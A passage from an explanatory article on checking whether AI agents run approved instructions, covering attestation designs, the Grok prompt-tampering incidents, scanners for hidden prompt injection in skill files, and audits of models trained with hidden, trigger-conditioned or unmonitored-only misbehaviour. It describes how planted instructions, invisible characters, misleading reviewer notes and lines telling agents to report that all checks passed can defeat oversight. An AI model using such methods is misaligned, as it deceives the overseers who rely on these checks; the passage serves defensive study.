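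Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and in their tests Llama Guard found only 54 percent of the unsafe content. The guardrail's code is also public, so a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful replies get through, and those replies would still carry valid proofs. The private agent could also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts and no executable code.

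### What the proof leaves out

That restriction would protect the guardrail, but it wouldn't help an overseer find out whether someone has changed the prompts. Suppose an attacker adds the credit card rule from the *Bad Memory* experiments to the bot's `SOUL.md`. The wrapper and guardrail haven't changed, so m stays the same. The bot recommends the card, the guardrail finds nothing unsafe in the recommendation, and the wrapper computes d from the real message and the real reply. The user's check succeeds just as it would have before the attack, and nothing in the proof reveals that the prompts changed.

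The proof is therefore evidence about one piece of the harness. It can reveal that a developer has dropped or weakened the guardrail, which is a change at level 2. It gives no information about the agent's standing instructions, its memory, or anything else the developer loads after the measurement.

A different wrapper could close much of this gap without publishing the prompts. It would hash the private files as they load, together with a secret random number that prevents anyone from testing guesses at a short prompt, and put the hash in the signed document. Users could then see whether the instructions had changed, but not how. An auditor with permission to read the files could publish the hash for the approved version.

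Bicakci proposes an arrangement of this kind for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. Applicants must not see the scoring rubric, or they would write for the model, but an appeal board should be able to confirm that the agency used the declared rubric. A signed record would link the hash of the application, the measurement of the model and rubric, and the resulting assessment. The board could then check which rubric and prompt template the agency used without revealing them to applicants.

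An overseer inside the company that runs the agent has an easier task. The company already knows its approved text, so it has no reason to leave that text out of the measurement.

### Measuring more of the agent, or its actions

Two other designs sign statements about different things. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform that measures nearly everything an agent runs on. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which monitors what an agent does on a shared scientific computer.

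| Design | What the signed statements cover | A change they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail and one reply | Any edit to the agent's prompts or memory |
| Omega | The platform, graphics chip, agent, model, policy, request and result | A misleading page that the approved agent reads and believes |
| AEGIS | Files opened, network connections, programs started and amounts of data | An altered instruction whose effects stay within the permitted limits |

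**Omega** runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, together with a graphics chip that has its own protected mode. The user first sends a nonce and checks the platform and the chip. When an application first runs, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour) and the rules on what the agent may do. It adds the user's request and the result to the final report. Bodea and colleagues treat prompts as untrusted until Omega has measured them, so an edit to the agent's built-in instructions should show up.

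Repeating the full attestation for every request would be too slow. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega keeps those measurements and adds only the new ones, which take about 0.2 seconds per request.

Omega also protects long-term memory. It encrypts each entry and numbers it with a counter that the storage system can't turn back. Without the counter, an attacker could replace today's memory with last month's, and every entry would still decrypt correctly. Encryption and the counter together stop the storage provider from adding fake entries or restoring old ones, but the agent can still save bad advice that it read on a web page.

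For such text, Omega relies on rules that limit the agent's tool calls. In five attack scenarios, planted instructions succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials without the rules and in none with them, although in one scenario this relied on asking the user for permission. The researchers wrote a rule to fit each scenario, which a real overseer could do only after guessing the attack. The planted text also kept some influence even with the rules in place. The largest model made the correct tool call 99 percent of the time in a clean context, 71 percent with planted text, and 81 percent with planted text and the rules.

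Bodea and colleagues used a protocol-checking tool to prove that a valid report must come from a genuine Omega system, provided the hardware works as promised. This proof applies to the design, not to the prototype they used to measure speed. They tested the prototype without two of Omega's main protections, measured boot and the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the component that measures them.

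**AEGIS** assumes that some malicious text will reach the agent. The operator declares which files, network addresses and tools a job needs, and how much data it may send. A program on each computer observes the agent's requests to the operating system and signs a summary of them every second. A central verifier compares the summaries with the declared limits and can slow the job down, cut off its files, suspend it or end it.

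Li and colleagues tested four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each one in all three trials, typically within half a second, and raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions. In a separate controlled test, it detected three of the four without its optional list of known attack phrases. The agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the attack. That is very little scientific data, but it is enough to hold a 256-bit secret key, which takes 32 bytes.

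This method can catch the effects of text that no one could have approved in advance, such as a web page. But many planted instructions ask for ordinary actions. An agent that followed the package rule from the *Bad Memory* experiments would use a permitted installer and address, so the limits would catch it only if they specified package versions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the declared limits, and that AEGIS assumes the operating system kernel, monitoring program and job scheduler are trustworthy.

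### Text that a hosted service adds

Omega runs its own copy of the model. Most agents instead send requests to a model on the provider's servers, as the OpenClaw agents in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests did. The provider may add its own instructions there, often for good reasons, and the customer's measurements don't cover them.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for such services. The service hashes the request it received and the reply it produced, and signs the two hashes together. The customer checks the hashes against the request it sent and the reply that arrived. If the reply comes in pieces, a chain of hashes shows whether anyone has removed, added or reordered one. The receipt can also record that a field was absent, so the customer can detect whether an intermediary added a system prompt to a request that had none.

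Guan cites an audit of 17 intermediaries, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models and that appeared in 187 research papers. Nearly 46 percent of the endpoints tested failed a check of which model was answering. A receipt would also help against an altered harness setting that redirects Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, provided something other than the altered harness checks the receipt. The server could rewrite the request, but it couldn't then produce Anthropic's signature over the original.

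Guan is unusually clear about the limits. A valid receipt does not prove:

- that the reply is true
- that the service used no hidden prompts, hidden documents or hidden policies
- that a particular set of model weights or hardware produced the reply
- that a change which a trusted intermediary made to the reply was correct or reasonable

The second item is the level 4 problem, in which an intruder adds a sentence after the service has hashed the request, leaving both hashes correct. AEX has an optional field in which the service can commit to the request it ran after declared changes, but this depends on the service declaring them, and a malicious signer can sign anything.

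For attestation to cover the added text, the provider would have to measure that text inside a TEE, just before it reaches the model. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that partly does this. It runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Customers can check the service's attestation against that policy.

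### Does publishing a prompt show what is loaded?

Providers can also publish their prompts. xAI began doing so after someone changed the prompt for its chatbot Grok's account on the social network X on 14 May 2025. Grok then brought up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company also admitted someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

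Less than two months later, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code change on 7 July had brought abandoned instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's account of the incident quoted some of those instructions, including one telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

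Anyone checking the published prompts would therefore have found nothing wrong while Grok was following other text. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would keep the copy current, but it might not have helped in July. xAI blamed the code that assembles the instructions, and an accurate copy of the main prompt file could still have lacked what that code added. In the terms used for a customer's own agent, the May incident was a change to the text and the July incident was a change to the loader, both inside the hosted service.

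When a company publishes its agent's standing instructions, outsiders can see the version it chose to post and hold the company to it. An attestation check also needs a measurement of what the service loaded, which publication does not provide.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In its 2024 announcement, as quoted by Willison (2024) and 9to5Mac, Apple promises to publish the software of every production version and list its measurements in an append-only log. The user's device sends data only to servers that can attest to running software on the list. If an employee installed an unlisted version, its measurement would not match and users' devices would not send data to that server, even if nobody had noticed strange replies.

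Apple could still approve and list a harmful version, but researchers would be able to inspect it. The guarantee covers a prompt inside the published software because the measurement includes it, but text that the software downloads later needs its own measurement, as does the text behind an approved hook.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires servers to keep no user data after they return the reply. This removes one place where a planted instruction could persist. But an agent that needs memory would have to store it elsewhere, such as on the user's device, and send it with each request.

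### Why the agent must stay out of the check

In the Proof-of-Guardrail demonstration, users asked for the proof in the chat, and the bot supplied it. This is convenient, and the signature prevents the bot from editing the proof. But an agent that may be compromised should not request the check, deliver the result or explain it.

The overseer has to choose both when a check happens and which nonce (a number used only once) the machine signs. An agent that decides when to request a check can do it at the start of a session and load the altered file afterwards. If it also picks the nonce, an attacker could have a clean machine sign a few hundred nonces in advance, and the altered agent would pick one of those.

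Letting the agent carry the result is less dangerous, but still carries some risk. The agent can't change a signed document, but it can withhold it and give a believable excuse, such as a server being down for maintenance. Birkholz and colleagues have a good rule that the relying party does not trust a machine by default. A missing result then has the same effect as a bad one, whatever the excuse. They allow a machine to carry its own result from a verifier to a relying party, much as a traveller carries a passport. That works when a program at the other end checks the signature. In a chat, though, the recipient is often a person who sees a long string of characters and will be tempted to ask the agent whether the result is valid.

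If the agent answers that question, the overseer is back to relying on self-report. One planted line in `SOUL.md`, such as an order to tell users that every check has passed, would defeat the check even if the hardware worked perfectly. Asking a second agent to interpret the result is not much better if it reads the first agent's messages, since those can carry instructions too. A short program on the overseer's machine can check the signature and compare the two values without a language model.

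The same separation has to exist inside the machine being checked. Birkholz and colleagues require that the part that takes and signs the measurements be isolated from the part it measures, so that the measured part cannot forge evidence about itself. Sokolov describes the problem with self-reports as "the witness is also the suspect". A harness that measures its own instruction files and signs the result with a key in the user's account fails this requirement.

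For an agent, it is better if the password server from the example acts on the result itself and no one reads it. The server sends the nonce to the TPM or TEE through a small program outside the harness, checks the reply and, if it passes, releases a password that expires after ten minutes. The agent learns only whether it received the password. If someone alters the agent's instructions just after a check, the agent can misuse the password for at most ten minutes before the next check, assuming the system measures the altered text when it loads.

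### Trusting the makers of the hardware

Every remote attestation relies on the manufacturer or cloud company that vouches for the chip, which is the root of trust. Someone who steals signing keys at the factory can forge flawless evidence for any machine. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code and protect the keys. Bodea and colleagues assume that the AMD and NVIDIA hardware works correctly, and they exclude physical attacks and *side channels*, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use.

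Researchers demonstrated physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. The risk from these attacks depends on who has physical access to the machine. If a company checks agents on servers in its own locked room, an attacker would first have to get into the room. A customer who checks a hosted model is in a weaker position, because the hardware is in the hands of the provider whose behaviour is in question, or of a data centre it hires. Attestation can still protect that customer well against a remote intruder or an employee who bypasses a review, as one did at xAI. It offers much less protection against a provider determined to deceive its customers and able to open the machines.

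Apple faced a version of this problem in 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most sensitive components there need attestations backed by at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key or dishonest supplier should not be enough to forge them. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to slip in a modified one. It was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer. Few organisations that run agents could demand as much from their suppliers, and most will have to decide whether an attestation from one manufacturer is enough for what the agent is allowed to do.

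## What reviewing the text and testing the behaviour can show

An attestation can prove that an agent loaded the approved text, but not that the text is harmless. Even a careful reader may not foresee what a model will do with it. If a reviewer had approved the package rule from the *Bad Memory* experiments as routine setup, the rule's hash would match the known-good value in every later session. An overseer also needs ways to judge the text and the behaviour it produces.

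### Attesting a property instead of a hash

In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected that a signed hash identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. The remote party wants to know whether the program obeys a security policy, and still has to take the maker's word for that. Hashes also work poorly when programs are patched. If users can install any combination of ten patches, the program has 1,024 legitimate versions, each with its own hash.

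An alternative, *semantic remote attestation*, runs the program inside a trusted virtual machine such as Java's, which executes portable code one step at a time. The overseer still verifies the virtual machine by its hash. The virtual machine checks or enforces properties of any program it runs and reports the result.

Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes. One was for a file-sharing network, where a dishonest member could direct a flood of traffic at a victim by announcing that the victim had a popular file. A server sent each member's virtual machine a small program that checked outgoing messages to ensure that members announced only their own addresses and offered only files they had. Members could use any file-sharing software that passed these checks. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without them. The other prototype, for a volunteer project that searches for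 large prime numbers, tested each computer's speed and arithmetic before the server gave it work.

The method relies on two features of Java. The code has a precise structure that other programs can analyse, and the virtual machine controls everything the code does. An instruction file lacks the first feature. A short program could attest that a `CLAUDE.md` has no invisible characters and no web addresses outside an approved list. But no analysis of the sentence "keep summaries brief and leave out setup details" alone can settle whether it will make an agent conceal something, because that depends on the model and the rest of the context.

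The second feature carries over better, because the harness controls the agent's tools. The harness could attest that every email went to an approved recipient, whatever the instructions were. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for scientific computers, does something similar with files and network connections. Its operators can write the limits themselves, start from a template, or have a language model infer them from a description of the task. An inferred limit may be wrong, so someone still has to review it.

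### Text that a reviewer can't see

The text a person sees when reading an instruction file often differs from the text the model receives. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that HTML comments disappear when a program displays a skill file as a formatted page, but still reach the model. Claude Code reduces this problem for `CLAUDE.md` by removing certain comments from the text it sends to the model.

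Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 cases, of which only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent. One ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI contained a hidden comment instructing the project's own agent to copy an access token to a place where it could leak. About two thirds of the cases came from projects that use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Anyone who can comment can imitate these notes, and 47 of them recorded approvals or bypassed checks.

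Hidden text alone is a poor sign of an attack. Even after the researchers filtered out routine software markers, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. Keyword searches were also unreliable. In a trial on one month of data, 116 of 123 matches were false positives, many of them from people discussing this kind of attack. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19 percent of them, and removing HTML comments stopped all the attacks.

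An attacker can spell out a message in Unicode characters that have no visible shape. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid instructions this way in trivia questions and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without tools or hints, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1 percent of the time. With a tool for running Python code, the rate was 0 to 11 percent. When the model had the tool and the system prompt explained that hidden characters were present, the rate reached 98 to 100 percent for the most susceptible combinations. An attacker who can edit standing instructions could add such an explanation, but it would be visible to a reviewer.

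An overseer can have a program reject hidden comments and suspicious characters before anyone reads the file. Graves warns against deleting every zero-width character, because some Indian scripts and combined emoji need them. Files that include pictures need a separate check. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put harmful instructions in the teaching images of 36 skills and tested the skills with five scanners. No scanner flagged more than 11.1 percent, and most of the alerts were about material that also appeared in the clean versions.

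### Lines that look like ordinary project rules

Many risky instructions are visible in the text. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) studied lines that reduce human control over an agent, such as "Push the tag without confirmation". It estimates that 5.8 percent of 1.53 million English-language skills contain at least one. About 70 percent of these lines apply unconditionally, and most have an innocent purpose, such as letting a job finish without interruptions. But they remove a checkpoint that could stop an attack.

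A keyword search can't classify these lines reliably because their meaning depends on the surrounding text. For example, "Push without confirmation" loosens control in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never". The table shows how several methods, including NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, performed on 400 lines, 61 of which loosened control.

| Method | Loosening lines found | Flags that were correct |
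|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 82% | 20% |
| Cisco's scanner, fixed rules | 2% | 14% |
| Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules | 21% | 21% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' definitions | 61% | 71% |

The scanners look for malicious content, so the test measures them on a task they weren't designed for. Still, GPT-5.4 did far better when the researchers asked it specifically about human control, which suggests that an overseer should ask a reviewing model precise questions, not just whether a file is safe. Vague warnings can also do harm, because between 13 and 29 percent of the scanners' flags fell on lines that tightened control, and an overseer who deleted those lines would weaken the agent's safeguards.

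### Detection and false alarms

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills that they had not used during development. They also built a pipeline that combines fixed rules, a trial run and a group of language models that assess the evidence. In the trial run, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in an isolated environment for up to five minutes, recording dangerous steps instead of carrying them out.

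| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms on benign skills |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft) | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 |
| YARA rules | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 |
| Cisco's scanner, fixed rules | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3-8B | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |
| The researchers' pipeline | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The trial run accounted for most of the improvement. When the pipeline's models had the record of the trial run as well as the skill's content, they caught 63 malicious skills instead of 54 and raised 5 false alarms instead of 21. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less even, because the pipeline used a much larger model. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that a trial run can miss dormant behaviour, so finding nothing doesn't show that a skill is benign.

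Even with this pipeline, most alarms on a large public collection would be false. One study that Sanko and Tian cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At its error rates, the pipeline would catch about 133 of the 157 and raise roughly 8,200 false alarms, so 1.6 percent of its alarms would be real. Cisco's fixed rules would raise about 54,000 false alarms on the same collection.

An organisation that checks only changes to its own instruction files has an easier task. If it has 200 files and each changes 0.4 times a month, the median in Madatha's survey, it has 80 changes to scan each month. The pipeline would raise about seven false alarms a month, which one person could review. This assumes that the error rates for skills also hold for instruction files, but nobody has measured whether they do.

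Results also depend heavily on the test set. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, caught 92.6 percent of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 benign ones. The developers generated the benign examples to contain no malicious behaviour, and they acknowledge that this affects the result. SkillFortify was also one of the five scanners that *MMSkillRisk* tested on images. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 19.29 percent of the skills in a public collection were flagged by at least one of five scanners. That is over a hundred times the share of skills confirmed as malicious in the study above.

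### Reviewers that the text can influence

A model that reviews a file has to read it, so text in the file could influence the verdict. An attacker could include an order to report no problems, or a subtler claim that a security team has already checked the file. The reviewers in the SICA experiment approved a harmful change even without such a claim.

Most of the evidence comes from code review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, all eight models tested were susceptible to cues such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe. In another, carefully refined descriptions of proposed changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers, though blunt wording sometimes raised suspicion instead. A third study, with only 100 samples, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. The refined descriptions are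 the more realistic threat because, as *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) points out, attackers can practise against a publicly visible review setup, while the reviewer has one chance to catch them.

Instructions to treat the file as data and never obey it can protect the reviewer, as can surrounding software that limits what the file can change. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a design in which text from a file can't add tasks or end the review early, though it could still lead the model to classify a dangerous line as harmless.

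Another study in *Trusting the Tool* found that separating code from its comments worked better than telling the model to distrust the comments. This is harder with an instruction file because its claims and instructions are all prose. An overseer could give the reviewer one line at a time, without the file's explanation of why the line is safe, but the reviewer would also lose the headings that show whether the line describes something to do or something to avoid.

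### How many tests are enough

An overseer can also test the agent on tasks with known answers. For example, it could ask the agent where to store an API key, or have it write a short program and check whether the code prints a private key. These tests can reveal altered behaviour even when the overseer can't read the text that caused it.

Suppose a hidden instruction shows its effect in a share *p* of tests, independently each time. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is

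1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 2 percent, 148 tests give a chance just under 95 percent, and 149 are enough to exceed it. The number grows quickly as the effect becomes rarer:

| Share of tests that show the effect | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These figures assume that the overseer recognises the effect every time it appears. If the scoring method detects it only 60 percent of the time, the share of tests that reveal it falls from 2 to 1.2 percent, and the overseer needs 249 tests.

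Clean agents also make mistakes. If a clean agent gives the same wrong answer in 1 percent of tests and an altered one does so in 3 percent, a single failure is weak evidence of tampering. The overseer has to compare failure rates, and needs about 525 tests to catch 95 percent of altered agents while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of clean ones.

These numbers don't help if the tests never contain the trigger. If an instruction takes effect only when a certain customer's name appears, a million tests without the name won't reveal it. Random tests that resemble real work would eventually include the name, but if it comes up in one session in 10,000, the overseer needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. Testing every name on the customer list would be much quicker, but the overseer would first have to guess that the trigger is a customer's name.

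### Comparing outputs with comparing hashes

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests of an agent's output miss a change to the agent, a failure they call *deployment-integrity blindness*. Their test agent had six components: the model, system prompt, tools, document retrieval, supporting software, and a final step that edits the output. Each component had an approved hash. They altered one component at a time and gave each version 120 tasks, such as answering factual questions, choosing a tool or refusing to reveal a secret. Nine runs with different models and random seeds produced 7,560 scored answers.

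The table shows how often each method accepted the answers as satisfactory or, in the last column, the components as unchanged.

| Altered component | Fixed scoring rules | GPT-5-nano as judge | Hash comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Model | 95.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| System prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Tools | 92.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Document retrieval | 89.0% | 94.6% | 0% |
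| Supporting software | 97.4% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Editing of the output | 61.9% | 77.4% | 0% |

On average, the fixed rules accepted 88.6 percent of answers from altered agents, a judge based on Qwen3-8B accepted 89.3 percent, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1 percent. Three scoring methods seem too few to support Su and colleagues' conclusion that stronger judges are blinder to tampering. Both model judges also accepted more answers from the clean agent than the fixed rules did, and the gap between clean and altered agents was wider for Qwen3-8B than for the fixed rules. GPT-5-nano is also a small model. The judges scored the quality of answers, and many altered agents gave good ones.

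In a more direct test, GPT-5-nano looked for signs that an agent had departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0 percent of answers from the clean agent and 52.6 percent from the one with an altered prompt, so its flags were useless as evidence. Another method, which identifies the model from its answers to 40 selected questions, was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, but it couldn't detect changes to the other five components. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) develops a broader method that tests whether two conversations came from the same model and system prompt, which might help a customer notice when a supplier has changed either one.

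Hashes scored perfectly partly because of how the test was designed. Every alteration changed a component on the list, and the attacker couldn't forge the list. In further tests, a harmless rewording of the system prompt failed the hash check even though every decision stayed the same. The check also missed an instruction added to the chat template, which formats messages for the model and wasn't on the list, although the instruction changed 77.5 percent of outputs.

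The researchers also hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On the ordinary tasks, an agent running Qwen2.5-7B made exactly the same decisions as the clean one. On 58 tasks with the trigger, 81.0 percent of its answers were harmful. The rate was 48.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 100 percent for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because more capable models follow conditional instructions more reliably. The hash comparison detected the altered prompt. When the researchers moved the instruction to the chat template, neither the ordinary tests nor the hash comparison detected it, and 86.2 percent of answers to triggered tasks were harmful.

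Su and colleagues also prove a limit on output tests. Let ε be the average difference between the clean and altered agents' output probabilities on the test inputs, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With N independent tests, the chance of raising an alarm on the altered agent can exceed the chance of a false alarm on the clean one by at most

N × ε

If ε is 0.0001, a thousand tests give an advantage of at most 10 percentage points. If ε is zero, the tests give no advantage, however many are run and whatever judge is used. The result covers tests that use only outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so it does not apply if an overseer changes the inputs or looks at the components.

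### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditing experiments give the investigator more freedom. Researchers train a model to have a secret habit or goal, and an investigator tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. In another experiment from that year, investigators who could only exchange text with the models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

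*AuditBench* uses an AI investigator so that researchers can repeat the search many times. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could finish each examination with ten guesses, and it succeeded if any one was right.

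| Access, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

More access didn't always help. Petri's transcripts led the investigator to the wrong hypotheses, and the models with altered internal activity often gave false confessions. The training method also made a large difference. The hardest models to audit had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded with these models only 22.2 percent of the time.

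These success rates come only from models that had a hidden habit. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also tested an investigator on an unmodified Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Under two of the prompts, the investigator correctly concluded that the model had no hidden habit in only 49 and 53 percent of trials. Many of its false reports described a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

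*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the trigger. The researchers trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out clear risks, only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the replies. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then gave each model a little further training on open examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only about 5 percent of the parameters. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than clean models did.

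The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false reports of having run code. Training 5 percent of the adjustable parameters produced 64 percent of the effect of training them all, but none for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have. However, the investigator has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and needs permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

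All these experiments looked for behaviour stored in a model's weights. An altered `CLAUDE.md` leaves the weights unchanged, so auditing the model alone would miss it. The overseer would have to question the agent with its usual files loaded, but reading the files is easier if they are available. Auditing is more useful for a hosted service, where the customer has no file to read and can't tell whether odd behaviour comes from the weights or from an added prompt.

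### What no detector can do

A perfect general detector is mathematically impossible. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no computer virus detector can always be right. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector reports, spreading if it is reported clean and doing nothing if it is reported as a virus.

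An instruction file could use the same trick by telling the agent to run the overseer's checker on the file and leak a password only if the file passes. A model's reply to a prompt of limited length is a finite calculation, so these theorems don't rule out testing every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of just 100 tokens. The theorems do apply to an agent that can also write and run programs with no fixed limit on time or storage.

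The theorems still allow detectors that are right most of the time, as antivirus software has been for decades. They also allow a checker that approves only files it can prove safe, though it will also reject some harmless ones. They don't apply to questions about the text itself, such as whether it matches a hash or contains an invisible character.

An overseer can also avoid having to predict the agent's behaviour by limiting its actions or restricting what people may write in its files. If an instruction file could contain only settings from a fixed list, such as the indentation style and the command for running tests, a short program could check every line. But developers could then no longer explain what they want in ordinary language, which is the main reason they write such files.
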